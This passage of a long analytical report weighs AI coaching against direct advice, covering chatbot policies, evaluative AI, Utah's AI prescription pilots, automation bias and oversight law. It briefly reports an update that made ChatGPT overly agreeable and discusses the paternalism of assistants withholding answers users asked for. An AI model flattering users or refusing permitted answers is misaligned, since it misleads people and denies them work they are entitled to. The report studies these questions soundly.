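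The practice claim also supports the claim about filtering errors. People need to understand advice to filter out its errors, so if their skills decline, a coach's errors become more dangerous even if they are no more frequent.

### How AI companies have adopted the idea

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), people bring ChatGPT "deeply personal decisions", including requests for life advice and coaching. In a post of 4 August 2025, the company wrote that when a user asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer", but should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI called this "guiding—not deciding" and said the new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

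Weighing pros and cons goes beyond the coach's role, because the AI may bring up a con that the user had never considered. The post also covers different risks from the Mollicks' guide. It mentions an update earlier that year that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. When a user asks about a boyfriend, false facts are a minor problem compared with an AI that has only the user's account of the relationship and tends to agree with the user.

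OpenAI sets out its broader rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". In the October version, OpenAI (2025) proposed giving users the information they need to decide for themselves, among other measures to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes. This company rule reflects the claim about filtering errors.

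The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". This guidance is a default, so users can presumably still ask for a straight answer.

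*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the spec's most direct passage on guidance. Under that passage, a model should not follow instructions only literally or aim at the user's immediate approval. It also should not privately decide what someone really wants, because a model that does so "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it and help them reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

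This leaves the choice with the user but lets the AI give its opinion. Mowshowitz's blunter summary is that the AI should warn people who are being idiots and then let them go ahead. He complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they are little help with difficult cases. A difficult case for a coach would be a user who is about to make an expensive mistake and has not asked for an opinion. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

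Anthropic sets similar aims in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about the character and behaviour of its general-access Claude models. It wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Relying on Claude is still acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then supply it, but the situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic also wants Claude to give frank advice suited to the person's circumstances, so the constitution hardly makes coaching the general rule.

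Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also built coaching-like behaviour into separate modes for students. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. These modes lead students through a problem with questions and hints, where the ordinary chatbot would usually give the solution. At launch, OpenAI's study mode was the ordinary model with extra instructions, and students could switch it off mid-conversation.

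In the Mollicks' scheme, these modes are closer to tutors than to coaches, because the problems they handle usually have a right answer. The main argument for them is that they give the user practice. The argument that guiding is less risky because the AI asserts less is weaker here, since a hint about a chemistry problem can be wrong in the same way as a solution.

### Evaluative AI

Researchers on decision support make a similar argument. For years, they tried to make AI advisers safer by having them explain their recommendations. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach, which he called evaluative AI. The person considers several hypotheses, and the AI provides evidence for and against each without necessarily recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study,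 contrasts this with the older "recommend and defend" approach, in which the AI gives an answer and explains why it is correct.

A doctor using an evaluative system might ask about disease A and learn which of the patient's symptoms support that diagnosis and which count against it. She could then ask the same about disease B. She chooses which hypotheses to examine and makes the diagnosis herself.

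One way to produce such evidence is to calculate its *weight*, which is the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

**weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false) ]**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients with disease A have a fever, compared with 20% of patients without it. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives the fever a weight of about 1.1 in favour of the disease. A rash that appears in 10% of patients with the disease and 40% of those without it has a ratio of ¼ and a weight of about −1.4, so it counts against the disease. If the two symptoms are independent, both among patients with the disease and among those without it, the weights can be added. The total is about −0.3, slightly against the disease. An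 AI that displayed this total for every possible disease would come close to recommending the one with the highest total.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a system based on weights of evidence. People who used it made more accurate decisions than people who received recommendations or only explanations, and they relied on the AI less. But they were slightly more prone than the people who received recommendations to under-reliance, or not using the AI's help when it is right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which the approach did not improve decisions.

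Evaluative AI supplies much of the content, so it is not quite coaching. Every weight it gives to a piece of evidence is an assertion, and a wrong weight could mislead the doctor as much as a wrong recommendation. The claim that the AI asserts less therefore does little to support Miller's approach, which depends on people comparing the evidence with what they already know and continuing to reason for themselves.

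Reicherts and colleagues tested something closer to coaching. They had 21 people use a simulated trading platform to build a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old who planned to invest for about ten years. Participants could choose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share. They worked with two assistants. RecommendAI suggested a set of funds. With ExtendAI, participants first wrote down what they would change in the portfolio and why, and the assistant then returned their text with its own comments inserted in bold.

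ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. The study had so few people that the difference in results is weak evidence for either design, but advocates of evaluative AI also take the complaint about effort seriously. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and describes the extra work as worthwhile mainly when the stakes are at least moderate and the person has time to explore the options.

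Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve some decisions, such as those made at scale. A bank employee with 300 fraud alerts to clear in one shift cannot weigh the evidence for and against each one.

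## The case for direct advice and for letting the AI act

The bank employee with 300 fraud alerts has no time for coaching. Many other people have the time but lack the knowledge. A founder who asks an AI whether she needs a licence to export a sensor to Brazil wants a fact she doesn't have. Asking what she already knows about the rules won't help, because questions can draw out only what a person knows or can work out, and she can't work out an export regulation by reasoning.

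Even a problem that looks ideal for coaching can involve missing knowledge. The team with the late launch knew who had noticed what in January. But if none of them had heard that a security review can run in parts while engineers are still writing the code, they probably wouldn't have thought of it during an after-action review. An adviser could have told them in one sentence. Schein allowed for such cases when he warned consultants not to withhold expertise from a client who needs it.

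Guidance also takes time. An hour-long review with five people takes five working hours, which is reasonable after a six-week delay but not after a ten-minute one. And some people need something done that they can't do themselves. Someone with acne may need a prescription, for example, and reflecting on the problem won't enable them to write one.

### The paternalism objection

Paternalism means limiting or overriding someone's choice for their own good. An adult who asks an AI a question has usually chosen to get an answer instead of working through the problem. If the AI could give a good answer but its designers make it hold back because they think reflection would be better for the user, they are overriding that choice. Advocates of coaching often appeal to people's autonomy, but autonomy includes deciding which decisions to think through oneself. A person may want to think carefully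 about having children and be happy to let someone else pick their phone contract.

The charge of paternalism doesn't apply to every coach. A manager who opens a coaching tool has agreed to answer questions. An AI that declines to answer because it lacks the facts isn't being paternalistic either. Few people mind when teachers withhold homework answers for students' own good, because the point of homework is practice.

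The objection is strongest when a general-purpose assistant coaches someone who came for an answer. OpenAI's 2025 statement that ChatGPT shouldn't tell users whether to break up with a boyfriend is close to this case, although there the AI also has a reason to hold back, because it hears only one side of the story. A simple remedy is for the assistant to give its opinion when a user says "Just tell me what you think." Coaching is then only a default, which is hard to call paternalistic if users know how to change it.

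### Total harm and the break-even point

The formula for AI-caused harm leaves out people's own mistakes. In the invented example of 100 people and $1,000 mistakes, the adviser gave 20 people bad recommendations and 10 followed them, while the coach misled only 2. Suppose another 18 coached people choose wrongly for reasons unrelated to the coach, such as not knowing a rule. Suppose also that everyone who gets a good recommendation from the adviser follows it, and everyone who rejects a bad one chooses correctly.

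| | With the coach | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices caused by the AI | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong choices people made on their own | 18 | 0 |
| All wrong choices | 20 | 10 |
| Total loss | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The coach caused a fifth as much harm as the adviser, yet the people it coached lost twice as much.

More accurate models would widen this gap. A coach that never introduced a false idea would save its users only $2,000, because the other $18,000 in losses comes from their own mistakes, while an adviser that never made a bad recommendation would save its users the full $10,000. A better coach might prevent some of those 18 mistakes by asking better questions, but it would still depend on what people know and can work out.

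The two designs do equally well when people with the adviser also make 20 wrong choices in 100. This happens when the adviser is wrong 20 times in 100 if people follow every recommendation, or 40 times in 100 if they reject half of the bad ones, as in the example.

But people also reject good advice. Suppose they turn down one good recommendation in ten and choose wrongly instead. An adviser that is wrong 25 times in 100 then leads to 12.5 wrong choices through bad advice that people follow and 7.5 through good advice that they ignore, which again makes 20. In general, the break-even point is where

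**a × f + (1 − a) × r = w**

Here *a* is the share of recommendations that are bad, *f* is the share of bad ones people follow, *r* is the share of good ones they reject in favour of a wrong choice, and *w* is the share of coached people who choose wrongly. Experiments on whether people catch an AI's errors help estimate *f* and *r*.

The equation assumes that all mistakes cost the same. The adviser's may cost more, because it sometimes goes wrong in ways that no person would. If everyone follows the adviser and each of its mistakes costs $2,000 instead of the usual $1,000, the break-even point falls from 20 mistakes in 100 to 10. Counting people's time raises the break-even point. If coaching takes half an hour longer and an hour is worth $40, coaching 100 people costs another $2,000, and the break-even point for an adviser whose mistakes cost $1,000 rises to 22 in 100.

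An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how well people would do without the AI. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI and asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that deals with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. An accuracy of 80% would be a great improvement where staff now get 60% of cases right, but a dangerous step backwards where they get 95% right. It also matters whether the errors are missed cases or false alarms.

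The better design therefore depends on the domain. An adviser should do better on questions that have published rules and checkable answers and that most people rarely face, such as those about export licences or tax deadlines. A coach has a better chance when the people involved know most of the relevant facts, as the team did after its late launch. Many conversations include both kinds of question, so it makes more sense to apply the break-even test to each question than to a whole product.

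### Utah's pilot for AI-issued acne prescriptions

An autonomous system has to manage risk without a person approving each case. Utah is testing one that prescribes acne treatment, in a one-year pilot that the New York company Nolla Health launched on 5 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

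The most important safeguard is probably the short list of things the AI may do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can select only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) explains that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor. These restrictions limit the harm a wrong choice can do. Unlike the wrong dose of a blood thinner, which can kill, the wrong cream may irritate someone's skin or waste a few months.

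A short list doesn't help if the spots aren't acne, so the pilot also needs a way to notice when a treatment isn't working. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients check in every week, and those who don't get the results they want move on to a clinician.

Physicians' involvement shrinks in three stages. Nolla's own account, which ABC News quotes, describes them as follows:

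- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients in the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human.

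ASCO AI in Oncology gives slightly different details, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly sampling in the third. In both accounts, the AI starts as an adviser to physicians and becomes an autonomous system in the second stage. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, call this step the "delegation boundary", because the system no longer needs someone to authorise each case. They want developers to record exactly what a system may do and under which conditions, and to withhold, downgrade or suspend its actions when those conditions are not met. They also note that a system can stay in an advisory role permanently.

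According to Nolla's post, the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, and moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but the number of patients is small. If a treatment seriously harmed 1 patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no such harm among the first 100 patients. The agreement target isn't very demanding either, since Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the launch. Agreement also doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, because the AI and the physician can make the same mistake.

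Sampling protects patients as a group better than it protects any one of them. Suppose that in the third stage the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one wrong prescription, but on average it misses nine. A reviewer may well discover after a month or two that something is wrong, but most of the people with the wrong cream have to rely on their weekly check-ins to catch the error.

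Supporters of the pilot compare the AI with no treatment, while critics compare it with a doctor. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says AI will matter most when it helps people get care "they otherwise would not receive". Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, mentions a shortage of workers, long waits and high prices. For patients who would otherwise go untreated, even a fairly mediocre prescriber could reduce total harm. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who commented on an earlier Utah pilot, is among the experts who want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, according to Sunil. A doctor is the right comparison for patients who would otherwise have seen one. The pilot will probably attract both kinds of patient, so the state would need to know how many there are of each to judge the benefit.

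### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, uses similar safeguards for a task with higher stakes. An AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) lists the AI's limits. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must ask about side effects, allergies, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. It must pass complex cases, or those with conflicting information, to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can always request one.

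Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, which is a serious objection to calling renewals routine. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. Tanner reports that Doctronic was still in that first phase in early November. After ten months, the pilot had therefore not yet tested the AI as an autonomous prescriber, only as an adviser to physicians.

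Early results from Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills are reassuring but limited. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state's AI office. Doctronic's analysis rated the risk in cases where the AI and clinicians disagreed as "minor-to-moderate" at most. However, outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A State of Utah presentation reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that the system generally erred on the side of caution. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data for the first five months came from Doctronic's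 own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

Too much caution does little harm while a physician checks every case, but once the AI works alone, each unnecessary referral uses up some of the time the system was meant to save.

### Who answers for an autonomous system

Advocates of coaching argue that a person who makes a decision can also be held responsible for it. Lawmakers can instead hold a company responsible for what its AI does. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The state has temporarily relaxed some of its rules for Nolla, but the agreement states that this is not an endorsement.

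Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a more general law that Utah has also drafted. Under the draft, anyone who controls a clinical AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output would be open to malpractice claims, just as a healthcare provider is. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, including the developer. The draft doesn't count after-the-fact checks or sampling as meaningful review, so a system in the second or third stage of Nolla's pilot could operate only under a special agreement with the state. If the draft became law, an injured patient might have a clearer claim against the maker of an autonomous system than a coached founder has against anyone, since the founder made the decision herself.

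A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, goes much further. It would let states license companies whose AI diagnoses and prescribes without supervision of each case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would get a full licence once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The weak point is the two-year provisional licence that comes first, which a company would receive automatically on its own sworn statement if the state hadn't decided within 90 days. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions of the bill in 2026, but neither passed one.

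### How advocates of coaching can reply

An adviser can be very accurate about the facts it has and still lack a crucial one. Drug Topics (2026) quotes an example from the Doctronic pilot. When a patient wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, the pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, but the AI can't. Designers can add a question about recent readings, and a good adviser will ask many such questions, but a form will still miss anything its designers didn't think of.

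Values are harder to collect on a form, because people often don't know what they want until they have thought about it. An engineer with a job offer abroad may tell an adviser that salary matters most, and get a sound recommendation based on that. If a coach asks what she would miss, she may realise that she doesn't want to live far from her father. An adviser could ask the same question, but it would then be doing some coaching before giving advice.

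Some decisions, such as whether the team should have launched on time with fewer features, also have no correct answer. Nobody can count the wrong choices in these cases, so the break-even calculation isn't possible and error rates can't show whether coaching or direct advice is better. An adviser could still usefully tell the team how much the missing features would have cost in sales, and let them decide whether launching on time was worth the lost sales.

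Finally, an adviser with millions of users can repeat one mistake millions of times. If 100 people each have a separate 10% chance of getting wrong advice and following it, about 10 of them lose $1,000 each. If all 100 instead follow the same AI's advice about the same rule, and there is a 10% chance that it has the rule wrong, the average total loss is still $10,000. But there is now a 10% chance that everyone loses money at once, $100,000 in total, and otherwise nobody does. The shared mistake is much worse than the separate ones if the 100 are, say, all the hospitals in a region.

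On the other hand, a shared mistake is easier to fix once someone finds it. Utah's pilot removed one drug from the list that Doctronic's AI may renew. A change like that covers every patient at once, while changing the habits of a thousand doctors means persuading each of them.

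## The case that a human decision-maker gives false assurance

Critics of human oversight think that the person in charge often neither catches the AI's errors nor answers for the result, though advocates of coaching rely on them to do both. Critics also argue that naming someone as the decision-maker can add to the danger, because everyone else stops worrying. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, says people think that if a human looks over the system, "then I don't have to worry about AI anymore".

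### Bainbridge's impossible task

Much of the argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated these systems partly because they thought human operators were unreliable. They left the operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

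People are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Some plants made operators write down readings to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task". The computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so operators can't repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operators have little basis for judging the result either.

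Taking over isn't much easier. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel when the alarm sounds, and is out of practice too. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

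### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while others had only their instruments. Those with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that it did not flag. They also made errors of commission, following its recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

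In a second experiment, the same researchers made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds. This supports the advocates' claim that responsibility makes people check more carefully, but people in an experiment know someone will soon check their work. A sentence in the terms of use saying users are responsible for their decisions is a much weaker prompt.

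Several factors contribute to automation bias, so no single measure will cure it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and screen design among them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow an AI when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. Attempts to improve this helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Because 20 of the 22 studies used novices, they are weaker evidence about experienced doctors or engineers working in their own fields.

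### Green on oversight policies

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a human to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that an official may overrule the algorithm, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on officials being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green argues that the evidence suggests they cannot, because people accept bad outputs and overrule good ones.

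He thinks the policies then do harm of their own by giving agencies a "false sense of security" about faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Adding a reviewer can make things worse. Suppose an agency would buy a fully automated system only if it got at most 5 decisions in 100 wrong. With a reviewer in place, the agency accepts a cheaper system that gets 10 wrong, because it expects her to catch 8 of them. If she catches only 2, then 8 wrong decisions in 100 get through, compared with at most 5 from a system good enough to buy without a reviewer. She prevents 2 errors, but the agency's confidence in her led it to accept at least 5 more. The cheaper system is the safer choice only if she catches more than half of its errors.

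Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. This is a lot to ask for every minor tool, and his evidence predates current language models. Still, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence that people can do the job a design gives them, whatever the technology.

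### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, but designers had left them without the information they needed, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

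She also discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, because she had been looking down shortly before the crash, but her job was the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had called humanly impossible 35 years earlier.

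Safety rules can create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure. According to Elish, an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to save the aircraft, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, and only the pilot is left to blame. Elish sees this in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people.

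Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't see the fault, which investigators traced to the software, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. But she points out that the two are connected, since people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

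### What European and American law assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias.

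None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as certain systems in education and asylum, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers, the companies that develop the systems, will only tell overseers that automation bias exists. They argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely. Providers can't control many of its causes, such as a heavy workload. The employer or agency using the system controls those, but Article 14 places its awareness duty on the provider.

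Enforcement would be difficult too. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could check the timing of decisions for signs of inattention. People also sometimes disagree about which decision was right. If a hiring tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, it breaks a common rule of thumb for fairness, but an overseer may still reasonably judge the process fair.

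Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under European regulators' guidance, a lender couldn't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

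This rule may soon change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the European Commission's proposed reform would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their position on the wider data protection reform (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states still had to negotiate the final law, so the existing text remains in force for now.

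In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must be meant to let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in guidance revised in January 2026. Because the condition concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, a hospital where doctors rarely look at the reasons could still be using exempt software. Green criticises this kind of untested assumption, that people will do the review they are able to do. The exemption also covers only software for health professionals, so a coach that helps patients choose a treatment can't qualify.

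### Which criticisms apply to coaching

These critics write mostly about people who approve what a machine has produced. In a coaching session, the person produces the content, which removes much of the problem. Bainbridge's paradox is that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. A team that has spent an hour reconstructing its own late launch is controlling the process in her sense, with the facts fresh in mind. It also has no alarm to answer, and she notes that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers".

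Errors of commission should also be rarer, because a coach that only asks questions gives people no recommendation to follow. Green discusses evidence that people can use an algorithm better if they decide for themselves before seeing its output, and coaching normally works in that order.

This protection weakens once the AI starts writing. When the coach in the late-launch example filled in its chart, the team was approving the coach's account instead of giving its own. At the end of a long meeting, people may read a chart with as little attention as Bainbridge's operators gave to the numbers they wrote down.

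Errors of omission carry over more fully. If the coach never asks about the load test, the team may never discuss it. A team without a coach could also overlook it, but would have less reason to think its review had covered everything. An orderly series of questions can feel like an expert's checklist, even if a language model chose most of them on the spot. Green also reports that algorithms can lead people to give more weight to whatever they highlight, and a coach's question highlights its subject.

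A coached employee can also still be in charge in name only, if her manager has already decided what the review should conclude.

The law gives companies a reason to call their products coaches. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't normally apply when the user makes the decision, and few coaching sessions fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. A coach that also grades people could be an exception, because those rules cover some systems that evaluate students' learning or workers' performance. An EU version of the PitchQuest simulator, with its hidden grades, might therefore need human oversight under Article 14 of the Act, while a coach for reviewing projects probably wouldn't. Lighter rules are reasonable if a coach leaves decisions to its users. But if it drafts their conclusions, the company has fewer obligations because of the label, even though the risk is no lower.

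### Who is responsible when coaching goes wrong

Blame may shift to the user even more easily in AI coaching than in Elish's cases, because the transcript shows the user giving the reasons and making the choice in her own words, while the AI appears to have only asked questions. Clients of human coaches are also responsible for their decisions, but the coach is responsible for how she ran the session. With software, the client is still responsible for the decision, and nobody is responsible for how the session was run unless the provider accepts that responsibility.

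It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| A question wrongly assumes that a founder needs an export licence, and she spends a month on it | The provider, by testing for false assumptions; the founder, by looking up the rule | Both, but mainly the provider if it sold the coach to exporters |
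| A summary omits the tester's warning, and a director blames her for keeping quiet | The provider, through better instructions; the team, by correcting the summary before sharing it | Both |
| Staff carry out a bad idea from the AI's takeaway document because their employer insists | The employer | Mainly the employer |
| The team hides a known security flaw from the coach and launches anyway | The team | The team |

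The law doesn't divide responsibility this neatly. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people. As Laux and Ruschemeier note, though, it doesn't count someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a "deployer", so a person who consults a coach at home has no employer with a duty to train her. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and stops companies from excluding their liability by contract. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a founder who lost only money would need another legal basis for a claim.

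A disclaimer that the AI makes mistakes and that the decision is the user's can be honest, and it is better than leaving users to guess. It becomes a problem when a provider uses it in place of testing and assumes that users will catch whatever the provider didn't look for. Green's demand for evidence would be fairly easy to meet here. A provider could put false assumptions into some of the coach's questions, leave important points out of some of its summaries, and count how many users notice. If most of them don't, the provider has learned that users can't reliably catch the coach's mistakes and that it needs to fix the coach.

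## Do people catch the AI's errors?

Researchers have often planted mistakes in an AI's output to see whether people notice, but the AI has nearly always been an adviser rather than a coach. No published experiment appears to have put a false assumption into a coach's question or left a point out of its summary. The closest evidence comes from experiments on advisers that ask questions before or alongside their answers. These experiments measure how carefully people check the AI's output and how often they show overreliance, which means accepting the output when it is wrong.

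### Clarifying questions before an answer

Zheng and colleagues compared an assistant that asked two clarifying questions with one that answered straight away. Ninety people used each assistant to work through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment in Chicago or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three firm requirements. The assistant recommended a plan in about 200 words, with a paragraph on each part of the decision. Of the three plans each person received, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one.

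In the smart lock scenario, for instance, someone who told the assistant she would rather fit the lock herself got a plan for doing so. In the flawed version, the lock took two weeks to arrive, but she needed it within one. She could catch this error by comparing the plan with the list of requirements, without any outside knowledge.

The researchers chose broken requirements over factual errors because people hardly ever caught the latter. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the assistant's own sources. That is a poor sign for any design that relies on users to catch confabulation.

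| | No questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged: all plans | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged: correct plans | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged: flawed plans | 39% | 52% |
| Named the planted error when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% |

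In the experiment, people who had answered questions spent less time checking and accepted more flawed plans. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show conclusively that these people noticed fewer errors.

With questions, people also accepted more of the correct plans. They accepted correct plans 24 percentage points more often than flawed ones, compared with 22 points without questions. They had become more willing to accept plans in general, but hardly better at telling good ones from bad.

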